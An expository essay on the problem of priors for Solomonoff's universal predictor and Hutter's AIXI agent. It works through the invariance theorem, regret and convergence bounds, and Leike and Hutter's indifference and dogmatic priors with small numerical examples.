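# The problem of priors in universal Bayesian agents

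## Universal priors and the agents that use them

A universal Bayesian agent is a theoretical model of a learner with unlimited computing power. It starts by assigning a probability to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, favoring shorter programs, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it makes observations. Ray Solomonoff published the method for prediction in 1964. In 2000, Marcus Hutter added actions and rewards and named the resulting agent AIXI. Neither Solomonoff's predictor nor AIXI can be built exactly, because no program can compute the probabilities they need, but theorists use both as ideals for evaluating real learning systems.

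Such an agent's performance depends on its *prior*, the probabilities it starts with. The problem of priors is the question of what could make one prior more reasonable than another before there is any evidence.

### Where Bayes' rule leaves off

Bayes' rule covers only how an agent revises its probabilities on new evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the revision into two steps: the agent sets the probability of every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero, then scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to one. The scaling preserves ratios, so someone who thought one surviving possibility twice as likely as another still thinks so afterwards, and that ratio comes from the prior. If a day of field research turns up a hundred ravens, all black, Bayes' rule alone doesn't determine whether this should raise anyone's confidence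 that the next raven will be black. The confidence rises under some priors and stays the same under others, and there are consistent priors under which it falls.

Subjective Bayesians, among them Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, accept this. The only constraint they place on a prior is coherence, which requires at least that the probabilities be non-negative and add up properly. Critics complain that on this view nearly anything goes. One reply appeals to theorems on the merging of opinions, which show that, under certain conditions, two coherent people must each be certain that their views will converge as they share more evidence, though this may take longer than they have. Another reply compares a prior to the premises of a deductive argument, which logic does not determine either. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, treats subjectivism as the establishment view among Bayesians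 and concludes from it that there is no universal prior, because any prior expresses assumptions about the world that suit some circumstances and not others.

Spreading probability evenly, the obvious way to avoid taking sides, has two problems. First, the result depends on how the possibilities are described. Suppose a square has sides between 1 and 4 centimetres long. An even spread over side lengths gives probability 1/3 to a side under 2 centimetres. An even spread over areas, which run from 1 to 16 square centimetres, gives the same proposition probability 3/15. Second, an even spread over an infinite list of hypotheses does not exist, because equal shares would have to be zero.

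The other problem is that a learner who gives every possibility equal probability learns nothing about cases it hasn't seen. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give a small example in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. An unknown function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range, and the data show that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it maps 0 to 0. But about 288 quintillion functions fit the data, and exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible value for 0. A learner who began with equal probability on every function therefore knows no more about the value for 0 than it did before seeing the data.

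Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed a solution to the problem of priors. He treated induction as the problem of continuing a very long string of symbols, and based a string's prior probability on the lengths of the computer inputs that produce it. The obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* describes the result as a single prior that can replace each actual prior in Bayes' rule. Subjectivists deny that any prior can do this.

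### Programs and machines

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow without judgement. To talk about all programs at once, we need a fixed definition of the machine, and the standard choice is the one Alan Turing described in 1936. A Turing machine has a tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. Its program is a table that lists, for each combination of state and scanned symbol, what to print, which way to move, and which state to enter next.

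The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a Turing machine with two states. In the first state, the machine prints 0, steps right and switches to the second state. In the second, it prints 1, steps right and switches back. If it starts on a blank tape, it prints 010101... for ever. Turing machines are simple, but most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, that for any computable problem there is a Turing machine that computes it.

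Turing also found that one such machine can carry out the computations of all the others. He wrote the table of a machine as a string of letters, in which the third state becomes DAAA and the symbol 0 becomes DC, so that it could be written on another machine's tape. He then constructed a *universal machine*, which reads such a description and carries out the steps of the machine it describes. There are infinitely many universal machines, because there are infinitely many ways to encode the descriptions. The *reference machine* is the universal machine a theorist chooses for measuring the lengths of programs, and is in effect a programming language.

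Solomonoff's theory needs a universal machine that reads its program as a stream of bits, from left to right, and writes output bits that it can never change. The code for a description also has to show where the description ends, for instance by starting with its length. This ensures that no description is the beginning of another, which keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than one.

### The universal prior, given two ways

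A *hypothesis*, in this setting, is a possible source of data: a rule that gives a probability to every finite string of bits. The fair-coin hypothesis gives every string of length $n$ the probability $2^{-n}$. The hypothesis "0 and 1 alternate, starting with 0" gives probability 1 to 0, 01, 010 and so on, and probability 0 to all other strings. The *hypothesis class* is the set of hypotheses that receive any prior probability at all, and the *weight* $w_i$ is the share that hypothesis number $i$ receives. The weights are positive and their sum is at most one. If $\mu_i(x)$ is the probability that hypothesis $i$ gives to the string $x$, then the *mixture* is the weighted sum

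$$\xi(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\mu_i(x).$$

The predicted probability that a 1 follows $x$ is $\xi(x1)/\xi(x)$, where $x1$ is $x$ with a 1 added at the end. This is ordinary Bayesian updating in compact form.

Nothing so far mentions computers. The first way to bring them in is to feed the reference machine an endless stream of coin flips in place of a program, and to ask how likely it is that the output starts with $x$. A given program $p$ of length $|p|$ comes up at the start of the stream with probability $2^{-|p|}$, so

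$$M(x)=\sum_{p} 2^{-|p|},$$

where the sum runs over the programs that make the output start with $x$ and contain no unneeded bits at the end. This $M$ is Solomonoff's universal prior in the form of a prior over data.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain why short programs get more of the probability even though no one set out to favour them. If all 10-bit programs are equally likely, each has probability 1/1024. A program that uses only its first 3 bits does the same thing whatever the other 7 are, and those 7 bits can be filled in 128 ways, so its total probability is 128/1024 = 1/8 = $2^{-3}$. The theory therefore again has an even spread of probability, but over *programs*, whereas Ebtekar and colleagues' was over functions.

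The second way is to write down a mixture over every hypothesis that a program can generate, and to give each one the weight

$$w_i=2^{-K(i)},$$

where the *Kolmogorov complexity* $K(i)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces hypothesis $i$ on the reference machine. (Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities involved can total less than one. The technical name for such an assignment is a semimeasure.)

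The two definitions are linked because the first coin flips can spell out the description of some machine, and the later flips then serve as its random input. The early bits thus pick a hypothesis, and the later bits draw data from it. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proves that $M$ is exactly a mixture if each hypothesis is weighted by the total probability of flipping any of its descriptions. These weights differ somewhat from $2^{-K(i)}$, which counts only the shortest description. A hypothesis with 32 descriptions of 15 bits each, for example, would get as much weight from them as another gets from a single 10-bit description. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, therefore call the two definitions equivalent but not necessarily equal.

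Sterkenburg reviews a theorem that the coin-flip construction, across all suitable universal reference machines, yields the same set of priors as the mixture construction across all computable weightings, so choosing a reference machine amounts to choosing weights.

### Three hypotheses, updated by hand

A toy machine with only three programs illustrates both constructions. Program 0 prints zeros forever, program 10 prints 0101 and so on, and program 11 copies the remaining coin flips to the output, which makes it the fair-coin hypothesis. Random flips begin with 0, 10 and 11 with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and these probabilities are the weights.

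Suppose the data 0101 arrive one bit at a time. Each entry under a hypothesis is that hypothesis's weight times the probability it assigns to the data so far.

| Data so far | Zeros | Alternating | Fair coin | Mixture (sum) | Updated probability of "alternating" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 7/8 | 2/7 |
| 01 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 5/16 | 4/5 |
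| 010 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/32 | 9/32 | 8/9 |
| 0101 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/64 | 17/64 | 16/17 |

The first bit fits the zeros hypothesis and the alternating hypothesis equally well, so their ratio stays at two to one. The second bit rules out the zeros hypothesis. Each later bit halves the coin hypothesis's weight relative to the alternating hypothesis, because the coin hypothesis gave that bit probability 1/2 and the alternating hypothesis gave it probability 1. After the last bit, the mixture gives a probability of 33/34 that the next bit is 0.

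The coin-flip construction gives the same total. The output starts with 0101 if the flips start with 10, which has probability 1/4, or if they start with 110101, which has probability 1/64. These probabilities add up to 17/64.

### What a low weight costs

The predictions would have been worse if the alternating hypothesis had started with a far smaller weight. To measure how much worse, we can use *log loss*, the usual measure of prediction error. If a predictor gave probability $p$ to the bit that then occurred, its loss is $-\log_2 p$ bits. The loss is zero if the predictor was certain of the right answer, one bit if it gave even odds, and three bits if it gave the right answer a probability of 1/8. A predictor's *regret* is its loss minus the loss of a specified comparison predictor on the same data.

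The bound takes three steps, and Sterkenburg's proof is as short as the one here.

1. Probabilities of successive bits multiply, so their logarithms add. The total loss of hypothesis $i$ on the string $x$ is therefore $-\log_2 \mu_i(x)$, and that of the mixture is $-\log_2 \xi(x)$.
2. The mixture is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them is $w_i\mu_i(x)$. So $\xi(x)\ge w_i\,\mu_i(x)$.
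3. Subtract the losses and put in the inequality (for any $x$ to which hypothesis $i$ gives some probability):

$$\text{regret}=\log_2\frac{\mu_i(x)}{\xi(x)}\;\le\;\log_2\frac{1}{w_i}.$$

In the toy case, the alternating hypothesis has no loss on 0101. The mixture loses $\log_2(64/17)$, about 1.91 bits, mostly on the second bit, where it had favoured 0. The bound is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. As the alternation continues, the mixture's total loss approaches 2 bits but never reaches it.

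If a hypothesis has a prior weight of $2^{-20}$, roughly one in a million, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that hypothesis's by at most 20 bits. This excess is negligible over a million observations, but it can make the forecasts useless over the first twenty. If the alternating hypothesis in the table had a weight of $2^{-20}$ and the coin kept its weight of 1/4, their posterior weights would become equal only after 18 bits of perfect alternation. Until then, the mixture would mostly forecast as if it were watching coin flips.

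The result is strong because it assumes little. It holds for every string of data, whether or not hypothesis $i$ is true. If the class contains the true source, a further theorem shows that the mixture's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability one. Under the universal prior, the bound on the mixture's excess loss relative to a hypothesis is that hypothesis's Kolmogorov complexity in bits, so the bound is tighter for sources with shorter programs.

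The formula gives no protection when a hypothesis is outside the class, because its weight is zero and the bound grows without limit as $w_i$ falls towards zero. Data can make up for a bad positive weight, at least for a predictor, but updating never raises a weight of zero. The mixture can then do well only if something else in the class forecasts the data about as well as the omitted hypothesis.

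### From predicting to acting

Solomonoff's predictor watches. Hutter's agent also does things, and Leike and Hutter set out the formal arrangement. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a *reward* $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The record of all actions and percepts so far is the history, and a *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every history. A hypothesis is now an environment $\nu$, which gives a probability to each sequence of percepts for each sequence of actions. Percepts may depend on what the agent has already done but not on what it does later. The mixture has the same form as before:

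$$\xi(\text{percepts}\mid\text{actions})=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(\text{percepts}\mid\text{actions}).$$

*Discounting* settles how much the future counts. Each step has a factor $\gamma_t\ge 0$, and the factors have a finite sum $\Gamma$. With $\gamma_t=0.99^t$, a reward a hundred steps further off counts for about 37% as much. With $\gamma_t=1$ for the first $T$ steps and 0 afterwards, the agent has a lifetime of $T$ steps and is indifferent to anything beyond. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ is its expected discounted reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

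$$V_\nu^\pi=\frac{1}{\Gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma_t r_t\Big].$$

AIXI is the policy that is optimal in the universal mixture $\xi$. After every history, it takes an action with the highest expected value achievable from there, breaking ties arbitrarily. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI for any countable class of environments and any positive weights, so both the class and the weights are inputs to the definition.

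To find the best action, the agent looks ahead through a tree of possible percepts and its responses to them. The weights in that tree change with each imagined percept, so the calculation already includes what the agent would learn. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which discusses AIXI as a formal limit of machine intelligence, notes that this implicitly settles the balance between exploring and using what the agent knows, with no separate rule for exploration.

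An agent may, for example, have to choose between two buttons at each step. The left button always gives a reward of 0.5. The right button gives 0 in environment A, which has weight 0.9, and 1 in environment B, which has weight 0.1. An agent with a lifetime of $T$ steps that always presses the left button collects $0.5T$. If it first presses the right button, it learns which environment it is in and can expect a total of $0.9\times 0.5(T-1)+0.1\times T$. The test is worth making when $T$ is greater than 9. If B has weight 0.01 instead, $T$ has to exceed 99, and an agent with a shorter life never presses the right button, so it never learns which environment it is in. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it forecast, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. The regret bound covers forecasts along the path the agent actually takes and doesn't limit how much reward it misses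 by not taking other actions.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for single agents that learn from reward, because its hypothesis class contains what are arguably the most general environments. It adds that a bad choice of prior weights can prevent AIXI from ever converging to optimal behaviour.

### The class and the weights

Two choices behind universal priors and the agents that use them remain unjustified. One is the class of hypotheses to consider. Solomonoff and Hutter include everything that a program can generate, and Rathmanner and Hutter defend this choice by noting that every physical system we know of is computable. Sterkenburg replies that this is still an assumption about the world, though a very broad one, and that it is hard to evaluate.

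The other is the weights. The regret bound holds for any positive weights, so it gives no reason to prefer $2^{-K(i)}$, and $K$ is defined only relative to a reference machine. The standard defence is the invariance theorem, under which changing the machine changes $K$ by at most a constant. Rathmanner and Hutter called the universal prior "completely objective" in 2011. Hutter's later work is more guarded. In 2015 he and Leike concluded that AIXI is "a relative theory" that depends on the choice of machine. In 2026 Ebtekar and colleagues, including Hutter, noted that Solomonoff induction has to choose weights for infinitely many programs and asked, "What justifies that prior?"

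## How the choice of programming language shapes the prior

Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently discovered the invariance theorem in the 1960s. It bounds how much a string's Kolmogorov complexity can differ between any two reference machines, but the bound can be arbitrarily large, depending on the machines.

### Complexities on two machines

Take two universal machines, $U$ and $V$. Because $U$ is universal, it can run $V$'s programs once it has read a description of $V$. Call that description $z$. It works as a compiler: if the program $p$ makes $V$ print $x$, then $z$ followed by $p$ makes $U$ print $x$. If $p$ is the shortest program for $x$ on $V$, this gives

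$$K_U(x)\le K_V(x)+|z|.$$

$V$ can run $U$'s programs in the same way, after some description $z'$, so $K_V(x)\le K_U(x)+|z'|$. Let $c$ be the larger of the two lengths. Then

$$|K_U(x)-K_V(x)|\le c\quad\text{for every }x,$$

which completes the proof. The number $c$ is the *compiler constant*. It depends on the two machines but not on $x$, so one value covers a ten-bit string, an encyclopaedia and a physical theory.

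If a hypothesis's description lengths on two machines differ by at most $c$ bits, its prior weights differ by a factor of at most $2^c$. This bound is about a thousand when $c$ is 10 bits and about $10^{301}$ when $c$ is 1,000 bits, which is only 125 bytes of code.

The coin-flip form of the prior obeys a similar limit, and Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short proof. Random flips begin with $z$ with probability $2^{-|z|}$, and from then on $U$ does exactly what $V$ would do with random flips. Therefore

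$$M_U(x)\ge 2^{-|z|}\,M_V(x).$$

Taking logarithms turns this into a bound on regret. On any data, the predictor that uses $U$ loses at most $|z|$ bits more than the one that uses $V$. If $|z|$ is 1,000, the average excess over a million observations is at most a thousandth of a bit per observation.

### The order of the quantifiers

The theorem applies when we fix the two machines first and then consider all strings. Sterkenburg notes that if we fix a string first and then choose the machines, the gap between the string's complexities on the two machines "can be literally anything".

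Changing the universal machine can greatly change a string's complexity. Let $x$ be a string of a million bits with no pattern that $U$ can exploit, so that $K_U(x)$ is about a million. Define a machine $V$ that reads one bit of its program. If the bit is 0, $V$ prints $x$. If the bit is 1, $V$ runs $U$ on the rest of the program. $V$ is universal because it can run any of $U$'s programs with one extra bit in front, but $K_V(x)=1$. This is consistent with the invariance theorem, because $x$ is built into $V$, so a compiler that lets $U$ run $V$'s programs has to contain $x$ and is therefore about a million bits long.

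The choice of machine can also increase complexity. If a machine ignores every program that doesn't start with a million zeros, and runs $U$ on whatever follows those zeros, it is still universal, but every string has a complexity of at least a million on that machine.

The order matters because a real learner has finite data and has to choose a machine before using the data. On an ordinary machine, a string of $n$ bits has a complexity of at most a little over $n$, since a program can quote it. If $c$ is larger than that, the theorem does not determine which of two $n$-bit strings is simpler. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that universal priors can distribute probability arbitrarily over the strings of any fixed finite length.

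### A hundred ones

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem for ordinary language in 1955. He defined a thing as "grue" if it is green and has been observed before a certain date, or if it is blue and has not. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about later emeralds. A speaker whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen" (the same definition with the colours exchanged) would have to mention a date to define "green", so the date in Goodman's definition is not enough reason to dismiss "grue" as contrived.

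We can restate the puzzle in terms of program lengths for two hypotheses about a stream of bits, "1 forever" and "1 for 100 steps, then 0 forever". The shortest programs for them are 5 and 20 bits long in language A, and 20 and 5 bits long in language B. Two agents, one for each language, observe a hundred ones. To keep the arithmetic short, the table leaves out all other hypotheses.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
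|---|---|---|
| Prior weight of "1 forever" | $2^{-5}$ | $2^{-20}$ |
| Prior weight of "1 for 100 steps, then 0" | $2^{-20}$ | $2^{-5}$ |
| Odds on "1 forever" before any data | 32,768 to 1 | 1 to 32,768 |
| Odds on "1 forever" after 100 ones | 32,768 to 1 | 1 to 32,768 |
| Probability that bit 101 is 1 | 0.99997 | 0.00003 |
| Loss if bit 101 is 1 | 0.00004 bits | 15 bits |
| Loss if bit 101 is 0 | 15 bits | 0.00004 bits |

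The first hundred bits do not change the odds between the two hypotheses, because both gave each bit probability 1. The agents have seen the same data and updated correctly, but they now predict opposite values for bit 101 with near certainty, entirely because of their different languages. Bit 101 then refutes one of the hypotheses, and the agents agree afterward.

The less favored hypothesis's 15-bit disadvantage is consistent with the invariance theorem. Each hypothesis is 15 bits longer in one language than in the other, so the compiler constant between languages A and B must be at least 15 bits.

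The regret bound also limits how often agent B can be wrong, even when we restore all the other hypotheses. If the truth is "1 forever", B's total loss is at most 20 bits, because that hypothesis has weight $2^{-20}$. B loses at least one bit each time it gives the bit that occurs a probability of 1/2 or less, so it can do this at most 20 times, however long the stream runs. For agent A, the limit is 5 times. However, the bound doesn't limit how late the last mistake can happen. A language with a short program for "1 for a million steps, then 0" would lead its agent to make the same mistake after a million ones.

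### From machines to weights and back

The theorem that choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing weights answers the objection that no real universal machine would have language B's program lengths, though not the objection that the language is artificial. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) proved the theorem in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* for all positive weights that a program can approximate from below. These include any computable choice of positive weights, even one that favours the switch at step 101. Sterkenburg calls the result a representation theorem.

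As the coin-flip construction showed, a machine's prior is a mixture whose weights depend on the lengths of its code words, the descriptions with which programs begin. Building a machine from chosen weights takes a little more work. Suppose we want to give two hypotheses weights of 3/8 and 5/8. We can write these as sums of powers of two, 3/8 = 1/4 + 1/8 and 5/8 = 1/2 + 1/8. The first hypothesis therefore needs code words of two and three bits, and the second needs code words of one and three bits. We can build a machine that runs the first hypothesis after reading 10 or 110, and the second after reading 0 or 111. No code word is the beginning of another, so the machine can tell where each one ends, and coin flips select the hypotheses with exactly the desired probabilities. Wood and colleagues do the same for infinitely many hypotheses, using a standard theorem of coding theory that guarantees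 enough code words as long as the weights add up to no more than one.

Sterkenburg (2015) sharpened the result in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, showing that we can obtain every universal prior by varying the weights over one fixed, standard list of hypotheses, and that computable weights that sum to one are enough. A subjective Bayesian's choice of machine therefore constrains the weights only in that they must be computable and give every hypothesis on the list some weight.

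Averaging over all the languages doesn't avoid the choice either. An agent that gave half its belief to language A's prior and half to B's would put a weight of about $2^{-6}$ on each of the two hypotheses. After a hundred ones it would give even odds on the next bit and lose one bit whatever happened, rather than risk losing 15. But the half-and-half split is itself a prior. Young proves that predictors spreading their weight over all universal machines produce the same set of priors as single machines do, so each average over languages is equivalent to using some single language.

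Another argument, due to Hutter, is that the weights $2^{-K(i)}$ are optimal because they never fall below a fixed fraction of any other permitted weights. Sterkenburg replies that every universal prior can be written with weights that have this property. The list of hypotheses includes mixtures, and one of them, say number $k$, gives weight $2^{-K(i)}$ to each hypothesis $i$. We can take its weight in the prior, $w_k$, and divide it among the hypotheses it mixes, so that each gets an extra $w_k 2^{-K(i)}$. The weighted sum is the same, so no forecast changes, but the new weights have Hutter's property. We could do this to agent B's prior, and B would still predict a 0 after a hundred ones.

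### Simplicity in which language?

Solomonoff presented his theory as a version of *Occam's razor*, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. The universal prior appears to express this preference mathematically if we count short programs as simple, but any other prior can also be described as a preference for simplicity. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that we can turn any probability distribution into a code by giving an outcome of probability $p$ a code word of about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. For example, someone who gives the grue hypothesis a probability of 1/8 can call it simple because its code word is only three bits long. Without an independent reason to prefer one code, the researchers write, "simplicity" is "a catch-all term for any possible preference we have".

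The role of program length also depends on the use of a fair coin. Sterkenburg proved in 2015 that replacing the fair coin with another computable random source gives the same set of universal priors, provided that the source gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability and that all the machines' code words have some chance of coming up. Suppose the coin lands on 1 nine times out of ten. A run of ten 1s then has a probability of about 0.35, while a single 0 has a probability of 0.1, so this ten-bit input is more likely than the one-bit input. Yet every prior we get with the biased coin is also the prior of some other machine with a fair coin. Sterkenburg concludes that the preference for short inputs is an artefact of one way of writing the definition. He concludes the same about the theory's supposed impartiality between programs of equal length, which Rathmanner and Hutter used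 to explain why short programs get more weight.

A weaker form of the razor does survive. The weights $2^{-K(i)}$ dominate all computable weights, in the sense that for any computable weighting $w$ there is a constant $C$ with

$$w_i\le C\,2^{-K(i)}\quad\text{for every }i.$$

So no computable prior can keep favouring complicated hypotheses throughout an infinite list. Whatever language we use to measure complexity, the weights must eventually fall at least as fast as $2^{-K(i)}$, up to the constant $C$. But $C$ depends on the weighting, and it can be large enough to allow any order among finitely many hypotheses, such as the handful that a scientist might be comparing. If we measure complexity in language A, agent B's weights require a $C$ of at least $2^{15}$, which is large enough to let B prefer the switch.

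### Convergence with probability one

Defenders of the universal prior can reply that the choice of language matters less as data come in, citing a theorem that Solomonoff proved in 1978. Suppose that a computable source $\mu$ generates the data, and that the predictor's prior gives $\mu$ the weight $w$. At each step, the predictor's expected excess loss over $\mu$ is the relative entropy between the two forecasts, which is never negative and is zero only if the forecasts are equal. By the regret bound, the total over all steps is at most $\log_2(1/w)$. Because this total is finite, the expected excess loss must shrink to zero, so the forecasts must approach the true probabilities.

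A standard inequality (Pinsker's) turns this into a limit on the errors in the probabilities themselves. If $\xi_t$ and $\mu_t$ are the forecast and the true probability that bit $t$ is a 1, then

$$\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}\big[(\xi_t-\mu_t)^2\big]\le\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,\log_2\frac{1}{w}.$$

If the true source has a weight of $2^{-20}$, the right-hand side is about 6.9. A forecast that is off by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such forecasts, over an infinite future, is below 700. With a weight of $2^{-5}$ it is below 175. Since the expected sum is finite, with probability one the sum itself is finite and the forecasts converge to the true probabilities. This holds for every universal machine, so the forecasts of two predictors with different machines also converge to each other.

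Some writers have also used this theorem to justify Occam's razor. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) reconstructs their argument as follows. Universal predictors prefer simple continuations of the data. They are also reliable, since they converge to the truth in essentially every case. A predictor that prefers simplicity in this sense is therefore reliable.

Sterkenburg objects that the proof makes no use of simplicity. It works for any countable class of hypotheses and any positive weights, so long as the true source is in the class. By the representation theorem, using a universal machine amounts to assuming that the source is computable, meaning that a program can generate it. "In essentially every case" means whenever the source is computable. He concludes that the argument shows only that predictors which assume a computable source are reliable if the source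 is computable.

A result by Wood and colleagues supports this diagnosis. The convergence proof needs only *dominance*, which means that for each hypothesis, the prior's probabilities never fall below some fixed positive fraction of the hypothesis's own. They show that some priors with this property do not come from any universal machine. One example gives probability exactly 1/2 to each value of the first bit and then follows a universal prior. Feeding coin flips to a universal machine cannot produce this prior, because some programs never print anything, so the probabilities of the two values sum to less than 1. The prior still has the same kind of guarantee as Solomonoff's.

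The bound is smaller for sources with shorter programs, so a defender could answer that simplicity explains the speed of learning, even if it does not explain convergence. But which sources have short programs depends on the language. Agent B learns quickly in a world full of switches at step 101. The theorem does not show that the world is more like A's short programs than B's, so we would need separate evidence or another argument to show that A's language is better.

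### Where convergence stops

Convergence does not settle the disagreement after a hundred ones. The error bound contains $\log_2(1/w)$, which a bad choice of machine can make arbitrarily large, as Young notes. The bound also limits only the total error, not when it occurs, so an agent with a finite lifetime may make most of its poor forecasts within that lifetime.

The guarantee also applies only to exact universal predictors, which nobody can run. Sterkenburg notes that computable approximations to two of these predictors need not converge to the same forecasts, even when the source is computable.

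Convergence with probability one still allows failure on some individual sequences. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, proves that for every universal machine there is another universal machine and an infinite sequence on which the two predictors' forecasts never converge to each other. The proof builds on Hutter and Andrej Muchnik's construction of a sequence that passes every computable test of randomness but on which some universal predictor fails to converge. Such sequences are compatible with Solomonoff's theorem because together they have probability zero under any computable source. Each must therefore be uncomputable. If a program could print the sequence, the source that always produces it would be computable, and both predictors would converge on it.

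Two predictors can disagree forever even though the invariance theorem keeps their total losses within a constant of each other. The theorem limits only the difference between the totals, so one predictor can do better at some steps and worse at others, as long as these differences roughly cancel.

Sterkenburg wrote in 2016 that any two universal priors are asymptotically equivalent, but withdrew the remark in his 2018 thesis. He gives a simpler counterexample for the probabilities of whole strings. Suppose two priors each put a weight of 0.9 on a different computable sequence. As one sequence unfolds, the prior that favours it gives the data so far a probability of at least 0.9, while the other prior's probability for the same data ends up at 0.1 or less. The probabilities they give to the whole string therefore don't converge, even though their forecasts for the next bit do.

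Sterkenburg contrasts this with an older family of predictors, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap developed for his inductive logic. After $t$ observations that include $k$ ones, such a predictor gives the next 1 a probability of

$$\frac{k+\lambda\gamma}{t+\lambda},$$

where $\gamma$ is the initial probability of a 1 and $\lambda$ determines how slowly the predictor moves away from it. Let $\gamma=1/2$, and suppose that 700 of the first 1,000 bits are ones. With $\lambda=2$ the forecast is 0.700, and with $\lambda=100$ it is 0.682. After a million bits with the same share of ones, the two forecasts differ by about 0.00002. Any two predictors in this family with finite $\lambda$ converge to each other on every sequence, with no exceptions. They achieve this by attending only to the frequency of ones, so they never learn that 010101... alternates. Universal predictors can learn any computable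 pattern, but they agree in the long run only with probability one.

All of these results are about predictors, and they don't guarantee that an acting agent will correct a bad prior.

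## Why an acting agent may never correct a bad prior

In the example of the hundred ones, bit 101 refuted one of the two hypotheses regardless of what the agents had forecast. An acting agent can prevent such a correction through its choice of actions. If it wrongly expects an action to be disastrous, it avoids the action and so never observes anything that could show the expectation was wrong.

Part of Solomonoff's convergence theorem does carry over to agents. Hutter proved that while an agent follows a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\mu$ that belongs to its class, its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value with probability one:

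$$V_\xi^\pi(h)-V_\mu^\pi(h)\to 0.$$

Here $h$ is the growing history, and $V(h)$ is the value from that point on. The guarantee covers only the policy the agent is following, so the agent may stay wrong about every other policy forever. Leike and Hutter used this gap to construct universal priors under which AIXI behaves extremely badly, and concluded that the invariance theorem can have no counterpart for AIXI.

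### The indifference prior

Leike and Hutter's simplest construction is for an agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps and two actions, 0 and 1. Let $U$ be an ordinary universal machine that takes a program and the agent's actions and prints percepts. They define a second machine, $U'$, which uses the first $m$ bits of its program as a key. Wherever the key has a 1, $U'$ flips the agent's action at that step before passing it to $U$. $U'$ is still universal, because a key of $m$ zeros leaves every action unchanged.

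Under the coin-flip construction of the prior, the key is random, so for a lifetime of two steps the keys 00, 01, 10 and 11 each have probability 1/4. If the agent chooses 0 and then 1, $U$ receives 01, 00, 11 or 10, depending on the key. If the agent chooses 1 twice, $U$ receives 11, 10, 01 or 00. Either way, each pair of actions reaches $U$ with probability 1/4. The first percept may reveal the first bit of the key, but this doesn't help the agent choose its second action, because the second bit is an independent coin flip.

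The agent therefore expects the same rewards whatever it does. Every policy is optimal under this prior, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

The construction works only if the key is as long as the agent's lifetime. If the agent lived longer than the key's $m$ steps, it would regain control after step $m$. Leike and Hutter note that predictors have a similar weakness. On a machine that has no programs shorter than $m$ bits, the error bound allows a mistake at each of the first $m$ steps. So the indifference prior does not yet show a difference between agents and predictors.

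### The dogmatic prior

A dogmatic prior can keep affecting an agent's behavior however much the agent observes. For any computable policy $\pi$ and any threshold $\varepsilon>0$, Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior under which AIXI follows $\pi$ for as long as it expects $\pi$ to earn more than $\varepsilon$.

1. Start from any universal mixture $\xi$ and define an environment $\nu$, the "hell" hypothesis. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ produces percepts with the same probabilities as $\xi$. From the agent's first departure onwards, $\nu$ gives a reward of 0 forever.
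2. Define the new mixture as $\xi'=\tfrac12\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$. Every environment keeps at least a fraction $\varepsilon/2$ of its old weight, so the new prior is still universal.
3. While the agent obeys, $\nu(h)=\xi(h)$. The posterior probability of hell is therefore
$$\frac{\tfrac12\,\xi(h)}{\tfrac12\,\xi(h)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)}=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon},$$
which does not depend on the history.
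4. Departing from $\pi$ is worth 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its expected value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. This is less than $\varepsilon$, and obeying is worth more than $\varepsilon$.

Suppose $\varepsilon=0.1$, the agent again has two buttons, and the policy is to press the left one forever. In fact, the left button gives a reward of 0.2 at every step, and the right button would give 1. The table shows the agent's view once it has learned the left button's reward.

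| | Posterior probability | Value of always pressing left | Value of pressing right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hell hypothesis $\nu$ | 0.909 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Original mixture $\xi$ | 0.091 | 0.2 | at most 1 |
| Dogmatic mixture | 1 | 0.2 | at most 0.091 |

After a million presses of the left button, the probability of hell is still 0.909, because both hypotheses predicted every one of those percepts equally well. A positive reward after a single press of the right button would refute the hell hypothesis, which gives such a reward probability zero. But AIXI expects 0.2 from pressing left and at most 0.091 from pressing right, so it never makes the test. It would press right only if it came to expect very little from pressing left.

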